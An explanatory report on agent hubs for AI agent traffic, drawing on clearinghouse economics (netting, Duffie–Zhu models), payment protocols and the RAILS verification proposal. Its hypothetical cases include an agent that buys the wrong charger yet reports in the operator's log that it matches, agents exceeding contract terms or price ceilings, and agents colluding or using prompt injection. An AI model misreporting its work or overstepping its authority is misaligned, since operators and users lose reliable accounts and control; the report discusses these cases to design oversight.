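# Competing and interoperating hubs for AI agent traffic

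## What a hub does, and how several hubs can be arranged

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as calling tools, placing orders or paying. Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and is responsible for it. Agents of different operators can deal with one another directly or through an agent hub, an intermediary that their messages, tasks or payments pass through and that can check, record or settle them. A hub that everyone used would have two advantages over direct dealings. It could offset debts among all its users at once, so that less money moved and the others lost less if one user failed, and whoever ran it could see activity as a whole. It is unclear whether either advantage survives when several hubs compete for the same traffic. Agent hubs are too new to have a record that would answer this, but financial clearinghouses have one. They have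 offset debts for well over a century, some alone in their market, some competing with rivals, and some linked to those rivals.

### How a clearinghouse works

A clearinghouse, or central counterparty (CCP), is a firm that becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer in the trades it clears. Rehlon and Nixon, in *Central counterparties*, a Bank of England primer from 2013, trace such firms to the late nineteenth century, when their main work was netting payments in commodity futures markets. The financial crisis of 2007–09 gave them a much larger role. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries agreed that all standardised over-the-counter derivatives should go through clearinghouses. (These are contracts that two parties make directly, off an exchange, and whose value follows an interest rate, a price or a borrower's credit.)

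Rehlon and Nixon's example starts with a construction company that has a three-year loan at a floating interest rate and would rather pay a fixed one. It asks its bank for a swap, which exchanges one stream of payments for the other. The bank (A) finds a dealer (B) that will take the opposite side. For the next three years, A and B depend on each other to pay.

Novation removes that dependence by replacing the contract between A and B with two contracts on the same terms, one between A and the clearinghouse and one between the clearinghouse and B. A then has no claim on B. According to *Central Counterparty Links and Clearing System Exposures* (2013), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, both must be participants, meaning firms that deal directly with the clearinghouse under its rules. The construction company reaches the clearinghouse only through its bank. Since the two contracts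 mirror each other, the clearinghouse collects on one whatever it owes on the other. As long as everyone pays, it neither gains nor loses when interest rates move.

The clearinghouse takes margin in case a participant fails to pay. Margin is collateral that each participant posts to cover the losses its own default could cause. Participants post initial margin at the start, and the clearinghouse requires more of it when prices swing widely or a position would take a long time to sell. They settle variation margin as prices change, usually every day. The participant whose contract has lost value pays the amount of the loss to the clearinghouse, which passes it on to the participant whose contract has gained, so three years of losses never build up into one unpaid debt. Participants also pay into a default fund, a common pool that covers losses beyond a defaulter's margin.

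Now suppose that B fails in the second year. The clearinghouse still owes A its payments, with nobody on the other side, so it looks for a replacement, often by auctioning B's positions among the surviving participants. If rates have moved against B, nobody will take over its side without compensation, and that compensation is the loss. In an invented example, B had posted $10 million of margin and paid $2 million into the default fund, and the auction leaves a loss of $16 million. B's own $12 million is used first. The clearinghouse then typically puts in some of its own equity, say $1 million, which gives it a reason to set margins carefully. The last $3 million comes from the other participants' contributions to the default fund. If the fund runs out, many clearinghouses can require the survivors to contribute more, usually up to a fixed limit. Any further loss comes out of the clearinghouse's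 remaining equity, and if that isn't enough, the clearinghouse becomes insolvent.

Losses seldom reach that far. Rehlon and Nixon report that when Lehman Brothers and MF Global collapsed, the firms' initial margin covered the losses at British clearinghouses. But clearinghouses have failed in Paris in 1974, after turmoil in the sugar market; in Kuala Lumpur in 1983, after defaults on palm oil contracts; and in Hong Kong after the crash of 1987, which closed the city's stock and futures exchanges for four days. A clearinghouse concentrates and manages the risk of default in one place, so everyone in the market depends on it.

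### Two kinds of netting

A party's exposure is what it would lose if its counterparty failed, after netting but before counting collateral. Netting means offsetting what a party owes against what others owe it, and can be bilateral or multilateral. *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2009) illustrates both.

Bilateral netting offsets what two parties owe each other across all their dealings. Suppose dealer B owes dealer A $100 million on credit default swaps, which are a kind of insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, and A owes B $150 million on interest-rate swaps. If they net these debts, A owes B $50 million, which is the most B can lose if A fails.

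Multilateral netting uses a hub to offset what a participant owes all the others against what they owe it. Suppose three dealers hold the same type of swap, and B owes A $100 million, C owes B $100 million, and A owes C $100 million. Bilateral netting can't reduce these debts, because no two dealers owe each other money. If a clearinghouse becomes the counterparty to each dealer, each owes the clearinghouse $100 million and is owed $100 million by it, so all the debts cancel.

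Real debts rarely cancel so neatly, and Rehlon and Nixon give an example with a remainder. Bank A must pay £8 million to C, C must pay £10 million to B, and B must pay £6 million to A. Settled one by one, these payments total £24 million. Through a clearinghouse, A and C each pay in £2 million and B receives £4 million. Clearing also replaces B's £10 million claim on C, which B stood to lose if C failed, with a £4 million claim on the clearinghouse. Smaller positions require less collateral, which leaves firms with more money to invest. The Bank of England's *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* (2025) lists this among the main benefits of clearing.

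The two forms can interfere with each other. If dealers A and B in the first example send their credit default swaps to a clearinghouse and keep their interest-rate swaps between themselves, the $100 million can no longer offset the $150 million, and B's possible loss on A rises from $50 million back to $150 million. Whether a clearinghouse lowers overall exposure therefore depends on both the trades it collects and the offsets it removes between existing pairs. Duffie and Zhu model this trade-off.

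### What would carry over to agents

Agents have nothing to net until they can take on obligations. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) treats an agent as part of finance once it can create or discharge obligations, for instance by buying data, routing an order or requesting settlement. In practice the operator owes the debt, so the participant in a hub would normally be a firm, perhaps running thousands of agents.

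Offsetting also requires debts that last for a while and are of the same kind. An agent that pays for each call immediately leaves no debt to offset. One sum of money can offset another, but a legal draft that one agent owes does not cancel a freight booking that another owes. Finance has the same limit. Duffie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2009) that a clearinghouse can clear only standard transactions, and that most of the credit default swaps sold by AIG, the insurer that nearly collapsed in 2008, would never have qualified.

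The second benefit is visibility, meaning how much of a participant's total activity, or of a chain of actions, a single observer can see. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) gives an example that shows why chains matter. A logistics agent has orders to book freight capacity under a price ceiling. It passes the search to a broker agent, which passes the booking to a carrier agent, which commits to a port slot above the ceiling. The slot is real and the payment is valid, so nothing looks wrong at the last step. Only an observer who can compare the booking with the original instruction, two handovers earlier, can see the breach.

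The need to see total activity has a precedent in the financial crisis of 2007–09. Rehlon and Nixon write that the crisis was worse partly because there was little transparency over large positions between pairs of firms. A firm could build up the same bet with many counterparties, each of which knew only its own share. The same problem arises when an operator's agents run up debts or repeat a harmful action with a hundred different counterparties.

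Netting and visibility are separate functions, and a hub may provide only one of them. A service could net debts using only a daily list of amounts, without learning what the payments were for. A message relay could log every instruction between agents without settling any payments. A regulator, an outside researcher or a rival hub would also need some further arrangement to see what the first hub sees. In the same interview, Duffie warned that most information about default swaps stays confidential even when they are cleared.

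### Proposals for agent clearinghouses

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) called for clearinghouses in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They expect the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media to control people's agents too by default, and they argue for agents that answer only to their users. An economy of such agents would have no platform to police it, and its billions of very small transactions would be too many to regulate one by one. Users would have little assurance that two agents were not colluding or that one had not manipulated the other.

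Kapoor and colleagues propose digital clearinghouses, which would secure transactions, guard against collusion and fraud, monitor for harm to third parties and give people recourse after misconduct. Clearinghouses would also stop agents from manipulating one another, including by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that another agent will read. Kapoor and colleagues think this would probably have to run through independent, secure servers, much as online payments do now. A clearinghouse could admit only agents with credentials, and users could add their own restrictions, such as allowing their agents to deal only with agents of similar capability. If credentials are required for admission, taking them away amounts to revocation, the withdrawal of an agent's or operator's permission to act.

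In a footnote, they argue that clearinghouses would not become the new platforms, because platforms bundle many functions and a clearinghouse would have one discrete role. This argument is not fully convincing. That role already includes screening, monitoring and recourse, and an agent that cannot trade without a clearinghouse's approval depends on it however few services it offers. Letting agents choose between several clearinghouses would reduce that dependence more directly, though each clearinghouse might then see less of the overall traffic.

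RAILS, the protocol that de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose, covers a narrower task in much more detail. It is meant to decide whether an agent met its obligation, who is at fault if it did not, and what payment should follow. In their worked example, a coding agent takes a job for a fee of $1,500 and posts $500 in collateral, which serves as margin. It fixes the bug but adds a software package that the contract forbids. The ruling releases $1,300 of the fee, withholds $200 to cover removing the package, and holds the collateral through a 24-hour appeal period. The case is hypothetical, so it illustrates the design without testing it. Both authors work at Evolutionairy AI, a company in Toronto.

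De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan distinguish a financial clearinghouse's authority to decide (what clears, who is in default, how much margin to take) from its pool of capital, which absorbs losses. RAILS takes on only the authority and leaves the money, including any default fund, to payment networks and other institutions. A hub built this way could order a defaulter to forfeit its collateral, but it would have no funds of its own to cover any remaining loss.

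Researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research, Columbia University and two smaller organisations have proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, which also uses collateral. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions*, the standard combines collateral with escrow and underwriting to protect users from financial loss when agents handle their payments or assets. All three proposals mainly address whether an agent did what it should have done and who pays if it did not. None of them is meant to offset debts, which is what clearinghouses were first created to do.

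### Five arrangements

Suppose operators X and Y want their agents to do business with each other. Their options depend on how many hubs there are and how those hubs relate. The European Systemic Risk Board's *CCP interoperability arrangements* (2019) describes the second, fourth and fifth arrangements below as they apply to clearinghouses.

1. No hub. X and Y deal directly. They can net bilaterally, and each has only its own records.
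2. One hub. Every participant deals through the same hub, which stands between X and Y as it stands between all the others. This gives the widest scope for multilateral netting.
3. Separate hubs. Several hubs exist with no connection between them, and parties must share a hub to deal through one. If X belongs only to the first and Y only to the second, they must deal directly or find other partners.
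4. Linked hubs. An interoperability arrangement joins the hubs, so that participants of one can deal with participants of another. X and Y each stay where they are. Where the hubs act as clearinghouses, novation now produces three contracts: X with the first hub, the first hub with the second, and the second hub with Y. The middle contract gives rise to inter-hub exposure, which is what one linked hub would lose if the other failed.
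5. Separate hubs that participants join in parallel. The hubs remain unconnected, but X, Y or both belong to more than one and choose a hub for each transaction. The European Systemic Risk Board calls this the "preferred CCP" model. It needs no contract between hubs, though it works only if enough participants bear the cost of a second membership, and a firm's debt may end up at one hub while the claim that would have cancelled it sits at the other.

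The fourth arrangement is more complicated for agent hubs, because a link between them could carry messages, debts or records without carrying all three. Two hubs might pass tasks back and forth while each settles its own accounts and keeps its own logs. Hubs could therefore be linked for netting but not for visibility, or the reverse. The choice among these arrangements depends on how much of each benefit survives under each one, which is a separate question for netting and for visibility.

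## Which hubs carry agent traffic today

As of late 2026, no single hub carries all AI agent traffic. Agents from different companies increasingly share protocols, but their payments move through competing card networks, payment companies and blockchains. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), a guide from the payments news site PYMNTS, warns merchants against waiting for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

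A protocol is a set of rules for the form of messages. Two parties that follow it can deal with each other directly, as two mail servers do when they exchange an email, with nobody in the middle who can see or stop the traffic. A hub is a service that traffic passes through, as Gmail is for its users' mail. The same company may offer both. OpenAI and Stripe wrote a checkout protocol for others to use, and each also runs a service that purchases pass through. The number of companies that support a protocol therefore doesn't measure how much traffic any hub carries.

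### Tools and messages

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, gives agents a common way to call outside tools, such as a database or a booking system. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe MCP as standardising how developers define a tool, how an agent passes values to it, and how results and errors come back. The agent's software sends each call to the server that runs the tool, so the records are in that software and on that server. Writing the protocol does not by itself let Anthropic see the calls.

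Agents use Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to find one another, compare capabilities and hand over tasks. As in the freight example, a task may pass down a chain of agents that the first operator has no record of. Neither MCP nor A2A offsets debts. An agent that follows these protocols can in principle work with any tool or other agent that also follows them, whoever built it.

A hub forms when someone puts a server in the path of agent traffic. A gateway is a server that a company places between its agents and the tools they call. It can check each call against the agent's permissions, keep a log, and cut an agent off from every tool behind it. A registry is a directory where agents look up tools or other agents. Its operator can see and remove entries, but doesn't see what two agents do after they find each other.

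How much a gateway can control depends on whose agents use it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by Australia's industry department, distinguishes three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules, and none of them can control the whole. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure that no central authority governs. A company's gateway for its own agents belongs to the first setting. If the company withdraws an agent's permission there, another company's gateway will keep accepting that agent unless the two companies have agreed to share such decisions.

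Support for common standards is broad. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation project for open agent standards, reports that nearly 150 organisations have joined. *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on further protocols so that their agents could communicate. Both make it easier for agents to deal with each other without a hub, or to move between hubs.

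### Checkout and permission to buy

Before an agent can spend money, a merchant needs evidence that a person allowed it to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through a mandate, a signed record that limits what the agent may do. According to De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, a mandate usually specifies a scope, a maximum amount, a set of permitted sellers and a time period. It can prove that a purchase was within the agent's authority, but not that the agent bought the right thing.

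Two other protocols deal with the checkout itself. Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), and OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). Both pass an order, its price and the authority to charge for it between agent and merchant. None of the three protocols offsets one purchase against another.

None of these protocols needs a central operator either, but the companies behind them run large services. When someone shops through ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers handle the request whatever protocol the merchant uses. The merchant's payment processor sees the payment, and may see payments from many competing agents. An agent can move between these services only as far as merchants allow. A merchant that accepts both UCP and ACP can sell to agents using either, but a card saved with one shopping service isn't available in another.

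### Card networks

Card networks are the clearest case of existing hubs, because every payment on a network passes through it. Visa and Mastercard have both added ways to identify agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol gives a merchant's website evidence that the visitor is an authorised agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token that works only for its permitted use, and checks that the buyer authorised the agent. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that both the merchant and the issuer (the bank that gave the buyer the card) know an agent is involved. Another Mastercard product, Verifiable Intent, records what the buyer meant to purchase.

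A network can see the amount, the merchant and the agent's credential for each payment it carries, but not the agent's payments over rival networks or most of the work that led up to a purchase.

Card networks also offset debts, and did so long before agents existed. They authorise purchases one at a time, then use multilateral netting to total what each bank owes and is owed, so that banks settle only the difference. This netting is among banks, so the buyer still owes the full price of each purchase, and an operator whose agents both buy and sell can't use it to offset purchases against sales. Each network nets separately, so a bank's debt on Visa doesn't cancel a claim on Mastercard.

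Visa (2026) says more than 175 issuers in 45 markets have joined Agentic Ready, its programme for testing agent payments. It says over 140 merchants, payment companies and other firms have joined a new part of the programme for businesses that accept payments. All these participants are preparing for agent traffic, but many may carry very little of it. The Paypers reports that Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told analysts that agent transactions were growing every week but were not yet significant overall, and that he called the present arrangements a patchwork.

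### Payments over the web and public registries

The x402 protocol, which Coinbase introduced in 2025, attaches a payment to an ordinary web request. When an agent requests data, the server replies with a price and a status code long reserved for "payment required". The agent repeats its request with a payment attached, and the server returns the data. A seller can check and settle the payment itself or use an outside service called a facilitator. The protocol has no hub of its own, but a facilitator is a hub for the payments of every seller that uses it.

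In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new x402 Foundation had taken over the protocol. The new foundation had 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google, Stripe and Coinbase. The announcement gives no transaction figures. It describes x402 as open to payments from cards to stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. *The x402 Foundation*, an undated Linux Foundation page, mentions only stablecoins, so support for other kinds of payment may be partly a goal.

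x402 settles each stablecoin payment separately. An executive at Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, says in the July announcement that such payments clear in seconds for a fraction of a cent. At that speed and cost, an operator has little reason to let debts build up for a hub to offset. Each payment appears on a blockchain, where anyone can usually see the amount and the two addresses, but not necessarily who controls them or what the payment was for.

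An agent with the right funds can pay any seller that accepts them, and no company has to enrol it first. Sellers on different blockchains may still want different tokens. Ripple, for instance, supports x402 payments in two tokens on its own ledger. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two standards competing to become the default for payments between machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) finds that crypto has no significant traction in payments, and says that its supporters still need to show with numbers that it serves agents better than centralised systems do.

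ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines three registries, which record agents' identities, their reputations, and the results of checks on their work. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out that the standard specifies where to record a check's result but not how to reach it. Because the registries are public, competing hubs could all read the same entry about an agent, but nothing requires them to do so or to turn away an agent with a bad record.

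| System | What passes through it | What someone in the path can see | Does it offset debts? | Can an agent act through a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | Tool calls, messages, tasks | Each end sees its own exchange | No | Yes, wherever others support the protocol |
| Gateways for tools | Calls by the agents behind the gateway | The gateway's operator sees those calls | No | Yes, but it needs permission there |
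| AP2, UCP and ACP | Mandates, orders, checkout details | Merchants, shopping services and processors see their own parts | No | Yes, if the merchant accepts the other protocol |
| Visa and Mastercard agent schemes | Agent credentials and card payments | Each network sees its own payments | Yes, among banks within one network | Yes, with a card on the other network |
| x402 with stablecoins | Payments attached to web requests | A facilitator sees its sellers' payments; the public sees blockchain entries | No, each payment settles separately | Yes, with funds the seller accepts |
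| ERC-8004 | Identities, ratings, results of checks | Anyone can read the entries | No | Yes, registration binds it to no hub |

### One purchase and its records

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan use a hypothetical purchase to show how these layers divide the records. A user sends a shopping agent to buy a 100-watt laptop charger from an approved merchant for no more than $60. The agent instead orders the 65-watt version for $45 and pays with a Mastercard credential. The merchant ships the charger as ordered.

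If the agent searched for the charger over MCP and the merchant sent it by courier, the records would be stored roughly as follows.

| Step | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The need for 100 watts | The user and the agent's operator |
| The user grants authority | Approved merchants and the $60 limit | The user and the operator; the network and merchant see what the agent discloses at checkout |
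| The agent searches | Tool calls and results | The operator; each shop's server has its own calls |
| The agent orders | A 65-watt charger at $45 | The operator and the merchant |
| The payment goes through | Token, amount and approval | Mastercard, the issuer and the merchant's processor |
| The charger arrives | Proof of delivery | The merchant and the courier |

Mastercard has a valid payment below the limit. The merchant correctly filled the order it received, so the user has no obvious ground for disputing the charge. Only the operator has both the request and the order, and the agent reported in the operator's log that the charger matches. The operator could still compare the two itself, so De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan overstate the case a little when they conclude that only a clearing service that makes this comparison can see the failure. But the operator may have to pay for the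 mistake, so the user and merchant have good reason to want somebody else to check.

### Connections between rivals

Several companies already connect competing payment systems. Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex* describes a wallet in which a ChatGPT user approves a purchase by fingerprint or face, and the card network creates a token for that purchase. The wallet works with all three networks, but each payment runs over only one of them. OpenAI can therefore see all of a user's purchases through ChatGPT, whichever card they use, while each network nets only the debts from its own payments.

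Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect works across networks, payment schemes, shopping platforms and agents, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale AI commerce in Asia-Pacific*. Mastercard has developed a payment option for agents with Alchemy, a supplier of blockchain infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs servers for much of the web, has added x402 to its agent-building tools and MCP servers so that developers can charge an agent when it calls a tool, Genfinity (2026) reports.

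These connections let an agent reach more than one payment system or add a payment to a message. Unlike a link between clearinghouses, they don't make one network responsible for the debts of another's participants, at least as their sponsors describe them. The market is closest to the fifth arrangement, in which hubs stay separate and participants join several. Adyen, Fiserv and Stripe, for example, belong to both Visa's testing programme and the x402 Foundation. If a later connection included a promise to pay, a failure at one hub could cause a loss at the other.

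### RAILS, a proposed clearinghouse for agent work

Card networks and x402 can move money without checking whether an agent did its job. RAILS, which de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan proposed in June 2026, would add a way to decide this. It is still one company's proposal, and there is no evidence yet that competing payment companies would accept its rulings.

RAILS starts with a signed contract and a file of evidence from the work. The contract states the task, who may act, what counts as success and how strong the evidence must be before money moves. RAILS grades each item of evidence by its source. An agent's own report ranks lowest, and the same report with the agent's digital signature ranks just above it. A signed statement from a witness and a receipt from a disinterested outside system come next, and neither outranks the other. A record from specially protected hardware ranks higher,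 and a mathematical proof ranks highest.

Several checkers then examine the evidence. They may be simple programs, language models or people, and each must declare what it relied on. In the standard version, a checker's vote has this weight:

weight = past reliability × 1, if everything it relied on meets the contract's minimum grade

weight = 0, if anything it relied on falls below that grade

In the charger example, the contract requires at least an outside receipt before the fee can be released. A language model checks the work by reading the agent's report that the charger matches, and votes to pass it. That vote is not counted, because it is based only on the agent's own report. Another checker compares the contract with a product specification from the manufacturer or a catalogue, finds that the charger is 65 watts instead of 100, and fails the work. The decision states that the agent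 stayed within its authority but did not do the task and is at fault, and it includes an estimate of the loss.

RAILS does not fully explain how it reaches this result. The standard rule is a weighted majority, yet in the worked examples one well-supported failure decides the outcome. In the charger case, another checker relies on the merchant's receipt and correctly votes that the payment and shipment went through. Separate rules for resolving conflicts could explain why the failure prevails, but de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave those rules to each contract.

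The last output is a settlement instruction to a payment system, which can be to release or refund a fee, hold or take collateral, pay a claim, or change the agent's reliability record. For the charger, the instruction is for Mastercard to hold the payment if it still can and make a reversal possible. The decision becomes final only if the evidence meets the minimum grade, confidence is high enough, no conflict remains open and the time for appeal has passed. RAILS relies on the payment system to carry out the instruction.

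De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested the design on 180 invented cases. When nine language models judged defective work using only the agent's own report, they wrongly approved between zero and 96.7% of it, depending on the model. With RAILS, the share was zero for all nine. This result follows almost directly from the rule, which throws out such reports before the vote. RAILS also refuses good work when the evidence for it is weak. In a separate simulation, which also used no real agent traffic, a strict minimum for every job let nothing through, while a minimum that rose with the money at stake let through 40.7% of jobs.

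RAILS doesn't cover what happens when there are several clearinghouses. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan cite Duffie and Zhu only to compare RAILS's collateral rules with the margin that financial clearinghouses collect. The RAILS design doesn't account for the main subject of Duffie and Zhu's paper, how clearing can break up existing offsets. RAILS decides each job separately and doesn't net the resulting payments, so even a single RAILS clearinghouse wouldn't gain the benefit of offsetting them.

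RAILS also has no procedure for deciding which ruling counts if one clearinghouse orders a refund and another orders payment for the same work. It keeps its reliability record on each agent private, so an agent with a poor record at one clearinghouse could look new at another. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan suggest that these records could feed a public registry such as ERC-8004, which rival clearinghouses could read, but they don't say which entries a clearinghouse would have to publish or whether its rivals would have to act on them.

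## How splitting traffic between hubs loses netting

Several hubs usually offset less debt than one hub would, because a debt at one hub can't cancel a claim at another. The loss in netting depends on how many firms take part, how many kinds of debt they owe one another, and how the hubs divide those debts. Duffie and Zhu worked this out for clearinghouses in a model they first circulated in February 2009 and published in 2011. At the time, regulators were debating whether credit default swaps should have one clearinghouse or several, and had two American and five European proposals to consider.

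### The model

The model has N participants, and every pair trades K classes of contract. A class is any group of contracts that a clearinghouse might clear together, such as all credit default swaps.

For each pair and each class, one party will owe the other something on a typical future day, but nobody knows in advance who will owe whom or how much. Duffie and Zhu treat the amount as a random draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The draws are independent, so knowing what A owes B in one class doesn't help predict what A owes B in another, or what A owes C.

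Only claims count towards exposure. If B fails while owing A $3 million, A can lose $3 million, but A loses nothing if it was the one that owed B. If a normal variable has an average of zero and its negative values are replaced with zero, its average becomes the original standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 of that standard deviation, so the rest of the calculation is to find the right standard deviation.

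Without a hub, A nets all K classes with B into one balance. Its standard deviation is s√K, which is less than Ks because some of the debts cancel. A has N − 1 counterparties, so its expected exposure is

(N − 1) × s√(K/2π)

Now suppose a hub takes over one class. A's N − 1 balances in that class merge into a single balance with the hub, which has a standard deviation of s√(N − 1). A still nets the other K − 1 classes with each counterparty separately. Its expected exposure becomes

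(N − 1) × s√((K − 1)/2π) + s√((N − 1)/2π)

### When a hub for one class helps

The hub lowers exposure if the second expression is smaller than the first. Dividing both by (N − 1)s/√(2π) gives

√(K − 1) + 1/√(N − 1) < √K

The difference between √K and √(K − 1) equals 1 divided by their sum, so the condition can also take the form

√K + √(K − 1) < √(N − 1)

Moving √K to the right-hand side, squaring both sides and collecting terms leaves

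K < N²/(4(N − 1))

For large N, the right-hand side is close to N/4, so a one-class hub helps only if the market has roughly four or more participants per class. The exact minimum is seven participants with two classes and 15 with four.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose 20 operators owe one another for two classes of service, data and computing, and s is $1 million. Without a hub, each operator's expected exposure is $10.72 million. If a hub takes over the data debts, each operator has an expected exposure of $7.58 million on computing and $1.74 million to the hub, for a total of $9.32 million.

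With only five operators, the hub raises exposure from $2.26 million to $2.39 million. The computing debts alone produce $1.60 million of exposure. Adding the data debts increases this by only $0.66 million when each pair nets the two classes together, because data debts often cancel computing debts. Sending the data debts to the hub instead adds $0.80 million. With only four counterparties, an operator gains less from netting its data debts across them at the hub than it loses by no longer netting those debts against computing debts.

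Classes also differ in size, and a large class is a better candidate for clearing. Duffie and Zhu define R as the expected exposure between two dealers in the class that moves to the clearinghouse, divided by their expected exposure in all the other classes combined. Clearing that class helps only if

R > 2√(N − 1)/(N − 2)

For the eight dealers then planning a clearinghouse for credit default swaps, R had to be at least 88%. With 26 dealers the minimum fell to 41.7%, and Duffie and Zhu doubted that credit default swaps reached even that level.

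### One joint hub against several

A separate result concerns markets that already have hubs. Suppose that an operator has a claim of $3 million on a data hub and owes $2 million to a computing hub. It could lose $3 million if the data hub failed. If one hub handled both classes, the operator's claim would be $1 million. When an operator has claims on both hubs, or owes money to both, combining them makes no difference to its exposure. A joint hub therefore does at least as well in every case. If A and B are the operator's balances at the two hubs, then

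max(A, 0) + max(B, 0) ≥ max(A + B, 0)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For any curve that bends upwards, the average of its values at two points is at least as high as its value at the average of those points. The condition on K and N assumes normal distributions, independent debts and classes of equal size. This result needs none of those assumptions, so it is much more general.

Depending on K and N, a one-class hub can raise or lower exposure compared with having no hub. By Jensen's inequality, exposure with several hubs is never lower than with one joint hub. Neither result implies that several hubs are worse than none. In the market with 20 operators, a data hub and a computing hub together would cut exposure from $10.72 million to $3.48 million, while a joint hub would cut it to $2.46 million.

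### Dividing the same debts between rivals

Rival hubs often compete for the same class of business. Every participant might join both hubs and choose between them for each transaction, or each hub might have its own group of participants. The table applies the model to both cases for the 20 invented operators. In the row where everyone joins both hubs, each pair's debts are split into two equal parts that vary independently. In the last row, each hub has ten operators, and operators in different groups deal with each other directly.

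| Arrangement | Exposure per operator if hubs take one class ($ million) | Exposure per operator if hubs take both classes ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No hub | 10.72 | 10.72 |
| One hub | 9.32 | 2.46 |
| Two hubs, everyone joins both | 10.04 | 3.48 |
| Two hubs, ten operators at each | 10.43 | 7.33 |

When hubs take both classes, parallel membership keeps 88% of the reduction that a single hub would achieve, and separate groups keep 41%. Separate groups keep less because each operator has ten counterparties at the other hub and cannot put its debts with them through either hub. If the two groups rarely dealt with each other, they would lose much less.

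More hubs would add to the loss, but slowly if every operator joined all of them. If H hubs divide all the debts equally and independently, exposure is √H times what it is with one hub, so four hubs double it and nine triple it. With 20 operators and nine hubs, each operator would have $7.38 million of exposure, still less than with no hub. This assumes that each operator can afford nine memberships. The loss would be smaller if an operator's balances at different hubs tended to have the same sign, because combining them would cancel little.

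Duffie and Zhu analyse the split by participant group in an appendix. This was a practical concern in 2009, when European and American dealers might have ended up with separate clearinghouses for credit default swaps. Duffie and Zhu found that whenever one clearinghouse for a class lowers average exposure, adding a second for the same class raises it again. In the first column of figures, for example, one hub saves each operator $1.40 million, but dividing the operators into two groups reduces the saving to $0.29 million.

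### Estimates for real dealers

Duffie and Zhu also fitted their model to data on major banks' derivatives positions. Their estimates suggest that, in plausible cases, a clearinghouse for credit default swaps alone would raise average exposure. A single clearinghouse for both credit derivatives and interest-rate swaps would probably lower it significantly, even with relatively few dealers.

In *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, Cont and Kokholm (2013) argue that these estimates make clearing look worse than it is. On market values from June 2010, Duffie and Zhu's simplest assumptions imply that a clearinghouse for credit default swaps needs at least 461 members to lower exposure. For comparison, SwapClear, a London service for clearing interest-rate swaps, had 38. The minimum is high because credit default swaps were a small part of the market, and the simplest version of the model treats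 a dollar of exposure as equally risky in every class of derivative.

Cont and Kokholm vary that assumption. If credit default swaps are three times as risky per dollar as other contracts, the minimum falls from 461 members to 54. If the classes also have a correlation of 10%, meaning that they tend slightly to gain together, it falls to 17. If the swaps are only twice as risky but the correlation is 20%, it is 11. Correlation lowers the minimum because two debts that usually run in the same direction seldom cancel, so a pair of dealers loses little by separating them.

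Their estimate of the extra risk comes from daily price changes between July 2007 and July 2009. The standard deviation of these changes was 0.98% of contract size for credit default swaps and 0.39% for interest-rate swaps, a ratio of about 2.5. Those years included the worst of the financial crisis, when default risk was unusually high, so the ratio may be lower in calmer markets.

Cont and Kokholm then model ten American dealers, using their reported positions, and ten identical European ones. Dealers clear 90% of interest-rate swaps and 85% of credit default swaps where a clearinghouse is available. The totals below cover all 20 dealers and assume independent, normally distributed exposures.

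| Clearing arrangement | Expected exposure relative to no clearing |
|---|---|
| Credit default swaps only | 1.02 |
| Interest-rate swaps only | 0.74 |
| Both, at separate clearinghouses | 0.64 |
| Both, at one clearinghouse | 0.56 |

Separate clearinghouses keep about four-fifths of the possible reduction in exposure here. The joint clearinghouse still has the lowest exposure, as Jensen's inequality implies. Cont and Kokholm therefore disagree with Duffie and Zhu about how often a new clearinghouse helps, but agree that one joint clearinghouse gives the most netting.

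A second hub can lower or raise exposure, depending on where its business comes from. In the same figures, when a clearinghouse for interest-rate swaps already exists, adding a separate one for credit default swaps lowers exposure from 0.74 to 0.64, because it nets debts that no clearinghouse handled before. If the second clearinghouse instead took credit default swaps away from one that handled both, exposure would rise from 0.56 to 0.64. An agent hub that brings in new debts can therefore add netting, even though merging it with its rival would add more.

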